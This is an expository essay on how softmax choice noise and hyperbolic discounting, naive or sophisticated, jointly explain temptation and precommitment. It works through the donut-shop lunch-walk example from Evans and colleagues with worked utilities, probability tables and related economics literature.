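# Temptation and precommitment explained jointly by softmax noise and hyperbolic discounting

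## The behaviour to be explained and the concepts needed

People often give in to temptation, taking a near option that they ranked lower when both options were far off. Sometimes they precommit, giving something up now to remove or avoid an option that they expect they would otherwise choose later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates both with a walk to lunch. Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but when she comes close to a donut shop, she turns off and eats there. Beth, whose tastes are much like Alice's, takes a longer route that keeps her away from the shop and eats a salad at the café.

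An onlooker sees only the routes Alice and Beth take, and each route has several possible explanations. Alice may have gone to the donut shop by mistake. She may have preferred the salad when she set out, then been tempted once the donuts were a few steps away. Or she may simply like donuts, though this fits less well because another branch of the same chain is slightly closer to her starting point, and someone who only wanted a donut would have gone there. Beth may have taken the long street by mistake, to avoid the shop, or for the exercise.

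What the onlooker thinks Alice values depends on how he explains her behaviour. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An onlooker who concludes that this person prefers smoking will predict tomorrow's cigarette very well but be wrong about what the person values. The slip has a simple mathematical form in softmax noise, as the pull does in hyperbolic discounting, and either one can produce Alice's walk. The problem is to work out how much each contributes, and when behaviour alone is enough to tell.

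### Utilities and plans

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, gives the example of Tom, a diner who cares about the quality of his meal. His utility is −10 for a bad meal, 6 for a good one and 8 for a spectacular one. The French restaurant is good on 90% of nights, bad on 5% and spectacular on 5%. The Italian is good on 60%, bad on 20% and spectacular on 20%. A restaurant's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability. It is 5.3 for the French restaurant and 3.2 for the Italian, so a perfect maximizer would eat French every night.

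Walking to lunch is a sequential decision problem, because each choice changes what the walker can choose next. The usual description of such a problem lists the states (the situations the person can be in), the actions available in each state, the transitions (which state each action leads to) and the utilities. In the textbook's version of the lunch walk, the states are squares on a street map, the actions are steps up, down, left or right, and every step takes the walker, Bob, where he meant to go. Bob gets a utility of 3 from a vegetarian meal, 2 from noodles, 1 from a donut at either branch of the donut shop, and -0.1 from each step.

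A single step is hardly good or bad in itself. Its worth lies in where it leads, so the expected utility of action a in state s adds what comes later to what comes at once:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + expected value of EU(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action Bob will take there. To value a step now, he therefore has to predict his own later choices, and a person can get that prediction wrong. With no errors and no discounting, Bob's options have the following values.

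| Walk | Steps | Meal minus cost of walking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path: short route to the vegetarian restaurant | 7 | 2.3 |
| Sophisticated path: long route to the vegetarian restaurant | 9 | 2.1 |
| Noodle shop | 5 | 1.5 |
| Donut South, the nearer branch | 4 | 0.6 |
| Naive path: Donut North, beside the short route | 5 | 0.5 |

Alice took the naive path and Beth the sophisticated path. The paths are named after the naive discounter, who wrongly expects to keep its present ranking, and the sophisticated discounter, who knows that it won't. Bob takes the direct path, and different tastes would not make him take Alice's or Beth's. However much he loves donuts, he can get the same donut at Donut South in one step fewer, and if he loves salad, the short route gets him to it two steps sooner. As long as walking lowers utility and the two donut branches are equally good, no set of restaurant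 utilities makes either woman's path the best one, so the model needs something besides tastes to explain them.

### Choosing with errors

One candidate is error. Under softmax choice, a person takes each action with a probability that rises with its expected utility:

P(a) = exp(α × EU(a)) / (sum of exp(α × EU) over all available actions)

The noise parameter α sets how closely choice follows utility. Despite its name, a higher α means less noise. At α = 0, Tom is equally likely to pick the French or the Italian restaurant. He picks the French one 55% of the time at α = 0.1 and 89% of the time at α = 1. At α = 10, he picks the Italian one less than once in a billion dinners. With an infinite α, he always picks the option with the highest utility.

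How often Tom errs also depends on how much worse the wrong choice is. At α = 1 he goes to the worse restaurant 11% of the time, but he would do so 26% of the time if the gap between the two restaurants were half as wide. Larger mistakes are therefore rarer, which is a reasonable first guess about how people behave.

The textbook uses softmax because it is simple and mathematically convenient, because psychologists have tested it on human choices, and because earlier work on learning preferences relied on it. The textbook also acknowledges that random error describes a bad throw, or a wrong guess about where a distant sound came from, much better than it describes the smoker's behaviour. His lapses are predictable, and he does not behave randomly in the rest of his life.

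### Discounting the future

The other candidate is the way people weigh future rewards. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every day of delay, so a reward d days away has weight δ^d, where δ is between 0 and 1. A hyperbolic discounter uses the weight 1/(1 + kd) instead. The discount constant k sets how steeply value falls with delay, and k = 0 means no discounting. The hyperbola drops sharply over the first few days and then flattens out, while the exponential curve keeps falling by the same proportion each day.

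That difference in shape is enough to make a person change her mind with no new information. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day can have either $100 now or $110 tomorrow. The $100 has no delay, so it is worth the full $100 to her, while the $110 is worth 110/2 = $55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are instead 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31 = $3.23 to her today and the $110 is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so she prefers to wait the extra day. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately, so the first calculation applies again and she takes it.

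An exponential discounter who halves value each day also rates tomorrow's $110 at 55 and takes the $100 today. She would also choose $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31, because delaying both sums equally keeps the ratio of their values at 100 to 55. A more patient exponential discounter, with δ = 0.95, prefers the $110 in both cases, and neither discounter's preference changes however far away the two sums are.

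The hyperbolic discounter switches when 100/(1 + kd) equals 110/(1 + k(d + 1)), where d is the delay in days before the smaller sum. She prefers to wait when 1 + kd is greater than 10k, which for k = 1 means that the smaller sum is more than nine days off. Setting k = 1 makes the arithmetic easy but is extreme, since it reduces a reward's value by about 97% in a month. A milder k = 0.2 gives the same reversal, with the switch at five days. Below k = 0.1 she doesn't reverse with these sums, because she is patient enough to wait even when the $100 is available immediately. Hyperbolic discounting therefore produces reversals only for pairs of rewards whose sizes and dates fall in the right range.

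Economists call this time inconsistency or dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) describes it as people putting off until tomorrow what they could do today, then continuing to procrastinate when tomorrow comes. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers a person who makes the best plan she can today, is free to reconsider it later, and finds that her circumstances turn out as she expected. It shows that she will, in general, stick to her plan only if she discounts all future dates at one constant rate, that is, exponentially.

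Suppose a person decides in 1956 how to split her spending between 1957 and 1958. She will confirm that decision in 1957 only if the weight she gives 1957 relative to 1958 is the same as it was in 1956. For this to hold for every pair of years, whenever she decides, each year of delay must reduce value by the same proportion, which happens only with an exponential curve.

Strotz distinguished discounting, which weights a day by how far off it is, from weights attached to a calendar date. A man may care specially about drinking champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that weight doesn't change as the day approaches. Weights that depend on how far off the day is can lead him to abandon his earlier plans.

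### Working backwards from behaviour

So far we have reasoned from preferences to actions, but an observer has to infer people's preferences from their actions. One method is to write down a model of how people choose and then invert it, asking which preferences would make the observed choices likely. Researchers who build probabilistic models of the mind call this Bayesian inverse planning, and a closely related method in machine learning is called inverse reinforcement learning.

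Take a single choice at a lunch counter. The onlooker considers two hypotheses about a customer: she likes salad better than donuts by one unit of utility, or she likes donuts better by one unit. Before she orders he gives the salad hypothesis a probability of 80% and the donut hypothesis 20%. These are his prior. She orders a donut. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what she did, and softmax supplies that number. At α = 2 a donut-lover orders the donut 88% of the time and a salad-lover 12% of the time. Bayes' rule tells him to multiply prior by likelihood and rescale so that the results add up to one:

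posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

His posterior, the probability after seeing the order, is now 65% that she prefers donuts.

Suppose instead that he thinks she chooses carelessly, with α = 0.5. A salad-lover would then order the donut 38% of the time and a donut-lover 62%, so his posterior for the donut hypothesis reaches only 29%. He draws a different conclusion from the same choice because he assumes a different level of noise. His assumptions about discounting matter too, since a salad-lover who discounts steeply may pick the donut quite reliably when it is near. An onlooker who fixes α and the discount rate k in advance therefore partly determines what he will infer about her preferences. In joint inference, he treats the utilities, the noise and the discounting as unknown and computes one posterior over every combination of them.

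### Where the ideas came from

Strotz's paper is also the origin of the formal theory of precommitment. Its epigraph is the passage from the *Odyssey* where Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A person who does not notice the inconsistency in her plans becomes, in Strotz's terms, a spendthrift. If she does notice, she can restrict her later choices, even at a price, or choose the best plan among those she will keep. Strotz reported that he precommitted himself by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, which lost him the interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. His answer was that people are uncertain about what they will want and what chances will come up, so they have good reason to keep their options open.

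Strotz discussed discount curves that overvalue near satisfactions but did not settle on a formula. The hyperbola came from psychology, where Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein proposed a version of it in the 1960s based on animal experiments. George Ainslie extended the work on preference reversals from pigeons to people. Many of his human subjects preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine, even though the larger payment came six months after the smaller one in both cases.

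Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, brought hyperbolic discounting into the economics of saving. He replaced the hyperbola with a "quasi-hyperbolic" curve, which weights successive periods by 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. With his illustrative values β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weight falls from 1 to 0.594 after one period, but only to 0.588 after the second. Nearly all the discounting occurs in the first period of delay. The mathematics is almost as easy as with exponential discounting.

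Laibson argued that assets which are hard to cash in, such as pensions and houses, work as commitment devices, and he counted over two-thirds of American household assets in 1994 as illiquid. As he partly acknowledged, that figure is weaker evidence of precommitment than it looks, because people also hold such assets for high returns or to spread their risks. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* argues that the pure hyperbola explains better than the simplified curve how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it, though with the drawback that knowing a person's past incentives no longer yields a unique prediction of her choice.

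In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) examined how a person's beliefs about her own future choices affect what she does. They credited Strotz and Robert Pollak with the two extreme assumptions, naive and sophisticated, and complained that later economists had picked one or the other without arguing for it. Their opening example is an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. They wrote that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most of us would put the job off when April 1 came. They offered this as an everyday observation, not as an experimental result.

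They also noted that researchers treat commitment devices as "smoking guns" because time-consistent preferences cannot explain them. That is true for people who never err, but with softmax noise, someone with time-consistent preferences will sometimes pay for a restriction, or take the long street, by accident.

Models for inferring preferences had mostly treated people as optimal apart from random noise. Evans and colleagues combined this noise with hyperbolic discounting in one model. Its possible agents are non-discounters, naive discounters and sophisticated discounters. Each agent has its own utilities and α, and each discounter also has its own k. The textbook presents the same agents as short programs. A reader can run these forwards to simulate a walk to lunch, or invert them to infer what the walker wanted.

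## How hyperbolic discounting produces temptation and precommitment

When one choice leads to another, a person's decision depends on both her discount curve and the choices she predicts she will make later.

The textbook shows why that prediction matters with a choice between $100 in four days and $110 in five, which she can change on day four. With k = 0.15 per day, the $110 is worth $62.86 to her today and the $100 is worth $62.50, but on day four she will prefer the $100. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 36 cents today to lock in the $110. If she assumes that she will still want the $110 on day four, she has no reason to pay, and she ends up with the $100.

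### One recursion, two predictions

Evans and colleagues build both kinds of person from a single recursion. They take the expected utility from the previous section and add a delay d, which counts how many steps ahead of the present an imagined action lies:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The agent now discounts each action's own utility for being d steps away, and the delay grows by one with each further step. The agent still chooses by softmax. C(s, d) is the choice it would make in state s if it valued everything as though s were d steps away. When it actually acts in a state, d is 0.

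What remains is the next action, a′. The agent has to predict it, and this is the only place where the two kinds of discounter differ:

- naive discounter: a′ comes from C(s′, d + 1)
- sophisticated discounter: a′ comes from C(s′, 0)

The naive discounter assumes its later self will measure delays from the present moment, so rewards that will be close by then still seem far off. The sophisticated discounter correctly predicts that its later self will start again with d at 0 and give the nearest reward a lot of weight. In the program that Evans and colleagues wrote for the naive agent, the difference is one argument in one function call.

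The sophisticated and naive discounters are equally patient. Both weight a reward by its distance from the present, so they would rank the same paths identically if they knew for certain where each one led. The sophisticated discounter differs only in forecasting its own later choices more accurately. It does this by working backwards from the last choice, using each predicted choice to predict the one before it. The naive discounter picks the plan that looks best from its current position, takes one step, and then plans again with d reset to 0, never noticing that its earlier forecasts were wrong.

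With exponential discounting and no errors, the two rules give the same forecast, because preferences never reverse. The distinction doesn't require an exact hyperbola. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes it for the quasi-hyperbolic curve that Laibson used.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a simple example. A person can buy a gym membership, which has a utility of −1, or go home, which has a utility of 0. Once she has bought it, she can still go home, or she can exercise, which has a utility of −16 followed by 30 one step later. With k = 1, when she is deciding whether to buy, the plan to buy and then exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 she gets from going home. Once she is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1,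 which is less than the 0 she gets from going home.

A naive discounter buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated discounter predicts that she would go home and that the membership would cost her 1 with no benefit, so she doesn't buy it. To get herself to exercise, she would need a way to bind herself, and she would pay up to 1 unit more for a membership that forced her to exercise. Skalse and Abate use the case to show that "the best plan" has no single meaning once discounting isn't exponential. The agent's preferences at the desk conflict with her preferences in the gym, and a modeller has to decide how she deals with that.

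### The restaurant problem as three choices

The walk to lunch does contain a way to bind oneself. Let Alice be a naive discounter and Beth a sophisticated one, with the same utilities and the same k, and let α be infinite so that neither makes random errors. Leaving out the noodle shop, each of them faces at most three choices:

- **A, at the start:** go to Donut South or head north.
- **B, at a fork two steps further on:** take the short road or the long road to the vegetarian restaurant.
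- **C, two steps up the short road:** turn into Donut North or carry on to the vegetarian restaurant.

In this version of the problem, a restaurant gives utility twice, on arrival for how the food tastes and one step later for how the person feels after eating it. The textbook leaves readers to find one set of utilities and one k that produce both walks without noise. One solution gives a donut +10 on arrival and −10 afterwards, and the vegetarian meal −10 on arrival and +20 afterwards, with k = 1 and no penalty for walking. The donut's utilities sum to 0 and the vegetarian meal's to 10, so without discounting both women would prefer the vegetarian meal from every point on the map.

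Donut South is four steps from the start, so Alice would taste the donut at delay 4 and regret it at delay 5. At the start, it is worth 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33 to her. The vegetarian restaurant is seven steps away by the short road, so it is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97. The other values follow in the same way.

| Standing at | Donut South | Donut North | Vegetarian, short road | Vegetarian, long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
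| A, the start | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| B, the fork | – | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| C, beside Donut North | – | 1.67 | 1.50 | – |

At A, Alice prefers to take the short road to the vegetarian restaurant, so she heads north. At B she still prefers this, so she takes the short road. At C the donut is one step away and worth 1.67 to her, while the vegetarian meal is worth 1.50, so she goes in and buys the donut. She has walked one step further than she would have for a donut at Donut South.

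The donut's value rises sevenfold over the four steps from the start to C, while the value of the vegetarian meal rises by about half. The donut gains more because the pleasure of eating it comes only one step before the regret. At the start, the pleasure has a weight of 1/6 and the regret a weight of 1/7, so they nearly cancel. At C, the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, so the pleasure counts 1.5 times as much as the regret.

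Beth works backwards. She correctly predicts that at C she would eat the donut. At B, she would therefore value the short road at 0.50, because it would end at Donut North, whereas Alice values it at 1.19. The long road leads to the vegetarian meal, worth 0.97, so Beth would take it. At A, she expects that going north will bring her to the vegetarian restaurant by the long road. That is worth 0.82, compared with 0.33 for Donut South, so she goes north, takes the long road at B, and eats the vegetarian meal.

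Alice and Beth differ only in how they forecast the choice at C, which is four steps from the start. Alice imagines it at delay 4, compares 0.24 with 0.97, and expects to walk past the shop. Beth imagines it at delay 0, compares 1.67 with 1.50, and expects to go in. A penalty of 0.1 per step, as in the earlier version of the problem, would change the numbers slightly but none of the choices.

### What the detour costs

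The long road is a precommitment because Beth gives something up by taking it. At the start, she values the same meal at 0.97 by the short road and 0.82 by the long road, and at the fork the difference is 0.22. She accepts this loss because she wouldn't reach that meal by the short road.

The detour also has to keep her from being tempted again later. The textbook's walkers can't turn back. Where the two roads meet again, the vegetarian restaurant is one step away and Donut North is three, so she values the vegetarian meal at 1.67 and the donut at 0.50. If the detour rejoined the short road right beside the donut shop, she would walk the extra steps and still face the same temptation.

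The textbook describes the situation as a kind of conflict between generations, in which the present self does better with foresight and the later selves do better without it. The present self does do better with foresight here, since from the start Beth's walk is worth 0.82 and Alice's only 0.24. But naivety helps only some of the later selves. After four steps, Alice is beside the shop with a donut worth 1.67 in front of her, while Beth is on the long road, five steps from a meal worth 1.19, so Alice is better off by the standards of that moment. Two steps later, Alice has finished the donut and is suffering the −10, while Beth is three steps from a meal worth 1.50, so Beth is better off.

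### How special the utilities have to be

The utilities above were picked to produce both walks. To see how much freedom there was in picking them, write D(t) for the value of a donut and V(t) for the value of the vegetarian meal when the restaurant is t steps away. Alice ends at Donut North if three inequalities hold:

- V(7) > D(4), so that she passes up Donut South
- V(5) > V(7), so that she prefers the short road at the fork
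- D(1) > V(3), so that she gives in beside the shop

Beth takes the long road if these three hold:

- D(1) > V(3), so that she would give in if she went that way
- V(7) > D(3), so that at the fork the long road beats ending up at Donut North
- V(9) > D(4), so that at the start the whole detour beats Donut South

The vegetarian meal has to be good enough that the agent sets out for it, but not so good that she would still choose it when next to a donut. These conditions limit its delayed benefit, v, which was originally 20, if everything else stays the same. With k = 1, Alice's first inequality becomes −10/8 + v/9 > 0.33, which requires v to be above 14.25. Her third becomes 1.67 > −10/4 + v/5, which requires v to be below 20.83. Her second holds whenever v is above 13.13, so the first already guarantees it. Beth has the same upper limit, but her lower limit is 15.75, set by the choice at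 the fork.

The original v = 20 is close to the upper end of the range. At v = 21 both women walk past the shop to the vegetarian restaurant, and at v = 14 both go directly to Donut South. Between 14.25 and 15.75 their routes differ in another way. Alice still sets out for the vegetarian restaurant and ends at Donut North, but Beth knows in advance that she would not find the long road worth taking once she reached the fork, so she goes to Donut South.

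The width of the window depends heavily on k.

| k per step | v for which Alice ends at Donut North | v for which Beth takes the long road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.1 | 11.45 to 11.83 | 11.58 to 11.83 |
| 0.5 | 13.49 to 17.00 | 14.44 to 17.00 |
| 1 | 14.25 to 20.83 | 15.75 to 20.83 |
| 2 | 14.77 to 24.86 | 16.73 to 24.86 |
| 5 | 15.14 to 29.03 | 17.49 to 29.03 |

With no discounting, as in Bob's case, there is no window, and with mild discounting it is narrow. At k = 0.1, the delayed benefit has to fall within a range about 0.4 wide for Alice and 0.25 wide for Beth. Only steep discounting allows a wide range of utilities. If v is fixed at 20 instead, both walks need a k above about 0.87, with no upper limit for these particular numbers.

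The steep discounting is a weakness in the example as an account of how people choose lunch. At k = 1 per step, a reward one step away loses half its value, and if a step is a minute's walk, few people can be that impatient. The example is more plausible if each step stands for a longer stretch of time, or if the smell and sight of donuts cause some of the temptation that the model explains by delay.

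Evans and colleagues note that each walk occurs only for a narrow range of utilities, which makes it fairly unlikely even for an agent known to be naive or sophisticated. If v were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 and everything else stayed at the values above, the probability would be about one in six for Alice's walk and one in eight for Beth's. At k = 0.1, both probabilities would be about one in a hundred or less. An observer therefore has reason to consider other explanations, including that a noisy agent took the same path by mistake.

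Splitting each restaurant's utility into an immediate and a delayed part widens the range of utilities that produce temptation and precommitment. Suppose instead that each meal gave all its utility on arrival, x for a donut and y for the vegetarian meal. With k = 1, Alice would pass up Donut South if y/8 > x/5 and give in at the shop if x/2 > y/4, so the vegetarian meal would have to be worth between 1.6 and 2 times as much as the donut. Beth would never need the long road, because she would prefer it only if the meal were worth more than twice the donut, and then she could walk past the shop without giving in. For her to take the detour to avoid temptation, k has to be above 1, and even at k = 2 the ratio of the meal's utility to the donut's must lie between 2.14 and 2.33. Delayed utilities make the detour easier to produce because they let a donut be nearly worthless from a distance and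 attractive from close by.

### When there is no long road

If the long road is closed, Beth can reach the vegetarian restaurant only by passing Donut North. Evans and colleagues distinguish two cases. If she values the vegetarian meal highly enough (v above 20.83 when k = 1), she correctly predicts that she will resist the donut, and she takes the short road. Otherwise, she knows that if she heads north she will give in at Donut North. At the start, she values that donut at 0.24 and one from Donut South at 0.33, so she goes to Donut South.

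At the start, she values the vegetarian meal by the short road at 0.97, almost three times as much as the donut she is about to eat. She gives up on the meal because she doesn't trust herself to get there. To an onlooker, she now seems to have simply wanted a donut and taken the quickest way to one. Alice, who has no such doubts about herself, takes the same naive path as before.

If Donut South were also closed, Alice and Beth would both end up at Donut North. Alice would expect until the last moment to walk past it, while Beth would know from the start that she would stop there. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* has a similar two-period example, in which a naive and a sophisticated agent make the same poor choice for different reasons.

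Beth's foresight makes her give in one step earlier than Alice, which illustrates a more general result. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that sophistication reduces procrastination when the cost of an activity comes first, but makes matters worse when the reward comes first, because sophisticated people then act too soon. They call acting too soon "preproperation". In the gym membership example, the cost comes first, and the naive person did worse.

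In an example where the reward comes first, a bottle of wine is worth 10 if its owner drinks it this year, 18 next year and 33 the year after, with k = 1 per year. Discounted to this year, the three options are worth 10, 9 and 11 to her. A naive owner therefore decides to wait two years, but next year she compares 18 now with 33/2 = 16.5 and opens the bottle. A sophisticated owner knows that she would open it next year, which makes waiting worth only 9 to her. She drinks the wine now for 10, less than the 18 that the naive owner gets by wrongly believing she will hold out for 33. The sophisticated owner would pay up to 1 unit to leave the bottle with a friend who would refuse to return it for two years.

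## How softmax noise alone produces the same behaviour

Carol is a noise-only agent, meaning that she does not discount and departs from her best option only because of softmax noise. She walks the same streets as Alice and Beth and gets the same utilities from each meal. Without discounting, a donut has a total utility of 0 for her and the vegetarian meal has 10. Each step subtracts 0.1 from her utility.

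At C, beside Donut North, the donut is one step away and worth −0.1, while the vegetarian meal is three steps away and worth 9.7. The gap is 9.8, so softmax gives

P(turning into Donut North) = 1/(1 + exp(9.8α))

Carol turns into the donut shop 27% of the time at α = 0.1, 12% at α = 0.2, and less than 0.01% at α = 1. Unlike Alice, who turned in because she valued the donut more at C, Carol values the vegetarian meal more at every point on the walk, even when she opens the door of the donut shop.

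Her noise is independent from step to step, so the probability of a whole walk is the product of the probabilities of its choices. At α = 0.1 she heads north 70% of the time, then takes the short road 44% of the time, then turns into Donut North 27% of the time, so she follows the naive path on 8% of walks.

| α | Donut South | Naive path | Sophisticated path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
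| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 8% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 5% | 47% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 48% | 51% |
| 1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 45% | 55% |

With these preferences, the probability of the naive path never exceeds 1/8, which is what it would be if three fair coin tosses determined the choices. The sophisticated path is common at every noise level in the table.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

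The sophisticated path is common because it is only two steps longer than the direct path. That is a loss of 0.2, which barely affects the choice at α = 1. The loss at C is almost fifty times as large, so Carol almost never makes that mistake at α = 1.

Noise can also produce Alice's walk through one small mistake, if the walker prefers donuts. A walker who values the donut at 10 and the vegetarian meal at 0 should go to Donut South, but Donut North is only one step further, so heading north lowers her utility by just 0.1. At α = 1 she makes that mistake 47.5% of the time, and she then almost always ends up at Donut North. For her to take the naive path less than one time in twenty, α would have to be about 30. An observer who considers only noise can therefore explain Alice's walk as either a large mistake by someone who prefers the vegetarian meal or a tiny mistake by someone who prefers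 donuts. Unless α is very low, the tiny mistake is far more probable.

The textbook illustrates how softmax noise depends on the stakes with a hiker whose short route to a mountain peak runs along the top of a steep hill. Reaching the better peak has a utility of 10, and falling down the hill has a utility of -10. A hiker with softmax noise can still take the short route, because falling is so bad that she rarely steps over the edge. In wet weather, when each step has a 10% chance of carrying her sideways, she sets out on a longer route instead. The chance of slipping is the same whatever the stakes, but a softmax agent "pulls themself together" when a lot is at stake.

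People do take more care over serious choices, but softmax models this rather rigidly because only the gap in value between the options matters. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, imagines someone who picks the better of two options 90% of the time when they are worth 0 and 1, but only 60% of the time when they are worth 100 and 101. Softmax with a single α cannot describe this person, since both gaps are 1. Ke's more general model can, because it lets a person become more error-prone as all the options improve.

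### A walker who foresees her slips

So far Carol's long walks look like accidents. Some of them are more than that. The recursion in the last section values an action by averaging over what the agent will do next, and what Carol will do next includes her mistakes. Standing at the fork, B, with α = 0.1, she expects to turn into Donut North 27% of the time if she takes the short road. That outcome is worth −0.3 from where she stands, and the vegetarian meal by the short road is worth 9.5, so

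value of the short road = 0.27 × (−0.3) + 0.73 × 9.5 ≈ 6.8

The long road leads to the same meal with no donut shop on the way, and it is worth 9.3. Like Beth, Carol has a good reason to take it, because she expects to do something at C that she would rather not do.

| α | Short road, seen from B | Long road, seen from B | Chance of taking the long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 50% |
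| 0.1 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 48% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 45% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 12% |

Closing Donut North before Carol set off up the short road would be worth 9.8 times her probability of slipping. This value is 4.9 at α = 0, where she chooses at random, and falls steeply as α rises, to 2.7 at α = 0.1 and 1.2 at α = 0.2. Near α = 0.4 it drops below 0.2, the amount she loses by taking the detour, so at higher α the short road is the better choice again. At α = 1 the closure is worth about 0.0005.

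Carol therefore has the most reason to precommit when she is least able to act on it. At α = 0 the detour would gain her 4.7, but she chooses at random everywhere, so she takes it only half the time. At high α she chooses well and doesn't need the detour. Her chance of taking it peaks in between, at about 56% near α = 0.12. Beth, who discounts but makes no errors, always takes it.

Softmax noise alone also limits how much an agent would give up to remove a bad option. If the option is worse by L, having it available loses her L/(1 + exp(αL)) on average. This loss is small when L is small, because the mistake hardly matters, and when L is large, because she hardly ever makes it. The loss is greatest when αL is about 1.28, where it equals about 0.28/α. At α = 0.1, she would therefore give up at most about 2.8 to remove a single bad option.

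Oddly, Carol would be better off walking past a dreadful shop than a mediocre one. If Donut North sold something 30 units worse than the vegetarian meal, she would go in only 5% of the time, and she would lose 1.4 units on average by passing the shop, instead of 2.7. Ke proves that in any model of mistakes that includes softmax as a special case, making one option worse can make the whole menu more valuable.

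*Anticipated Stochastic Choice* lists randomness in a person's own later choices as a possible source of this demand for commitment, along with temptation and regret. A commitment device is therefore weaker evidence of time inconsistency than it looks, even when its owner bought it deliberately.

The restaurant example overstates the case somewhat, because in the three-choice version Carol cannot make a mistake once she is on the long road. On the textbook's full map, she could still turn towards Donut North where the two roads meet again. Beth is safe from temptation there, but Carol would lose 10.2 by turning the wrong way, and at α = 0.1 she would do so about as often as at C. Distance from the donut protects a discounter, but a noisy walker needs a route with fewer chances to make a serious mistake, and that may be a different route.

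### A walker who does not foresee them

If Carol instead plans as if she will never err, she still slips at C as often as before. But at the fork she expects a utility of 9.5 from the short road and 9.3 from the long one, so she sees no reason for the detour. At α = 0.1 she still takes the long road 49.5% of the time, because with that much noise a difference of 0.2 barely affects her choice. She took it 56% of the time when she foresaw her errors, so an observer would need to watch several hundred walks past the fork to tell the two ways of planning apart.

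An offer to close the shop would reveal more, because Carol would value it at 2.7 if she had foresight and at nothing if she did not. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, generalizes this idea into a method that compares the options a person commits to in advance with the random choices she later makes when she is free to choose. Someone who often deviates but passes up profitable commitments does not foresee her deviations.

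Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, has the same contrast. According to the textbook, a program using the standard algorithm Q-learning estimates the value of its actions as though it would stop acting at random afterwards. A program using another algorithm, SARSA, includes its own random exploration in the estimate.

Evans and colleagues' agents all anticipate their own noise. Even the naive discounter averages over softmax choices when it predicts its later actions, so it is naive only about its discounting. At a low enough α, it could take the long road for Carol's reason while unaware of Beth's.

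### What the noise may stand for

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight and that a person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Softmax is Luce's rule with exp(α × expected utility) as the weight. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is available. This is sometimes wrong, as in what economists call the duplication problem. If Donut North had two identical doors side by side and Carol treated them as separate options, her chance of going in at α = 0.1 would rise from 27% to 43%.

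The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula differently in the 1970s. Suppose each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the person takes the option with the higher total. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Carol goes into Donut North when the donut's shock exceeds the vegetarian meal's by more than 9.8. This happens often at α = 0.1, where each shock has a standard deviation of about 13, but rarely at α = 1, where the standard deviation is only 1.3.

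The formula does not specify what the shocks are. They may be errors, as when Carol misjudges how much she will enjoy a meal. They may be lapses of attention, as when she is thinking about work and follows the smell of sugar. Or they may be passing changes of taste, so that on some days she really does want a donut more. In that case, her lunch at Donut North was not a failure. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) describes a common interpretation in which a person has a settled value for each option, and the larger the difference in value, the more reliably she picks the better one. On that interpretation, options she picks equally often are equally good.

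At C, errors and changes of taste produce identical choices. Ke shows that their effects differ one step earlier, when the person chooses which options to face. If the shocks are errors, a menu is worth the average of its options' true utilities, weighted by the chance of picking each option. If the shocks are changes of taste, the menu is worth the expected value of the best option on the day, shock included, so an extra option can only help.

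At α = 0.1, closing Donut North leaves Carol 2.7 better off if her visits there are mistakes, but 3.2 worse off if they are changes of taste, because she loses the chance to have a donut on the days she wants one. At the fork, she would take the long road 56% of the time if she expects mistakes and 42% if she expects changes of taste. A noise-only agent has a reason to precommit only if the noise is interpreted as error, or as inattention that works like error.

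A person's patience can also vary randomly, and her choices then start to resemble hyperbolic discounting. *Variable time preference* (He, Golman and Bhatia, 2019) studies an exponential discounter with softmax noise whose discount factor changes from one choice to the next. Suppose the factor is 0.2 per month on 55% of occasions and 0.8 on the rest, with α = 1 per dollar. Offered $5 now or $10 in a month, this person waits 45% of the time. Offered $5 in one month or $10 in two, she waits 61% of the time.

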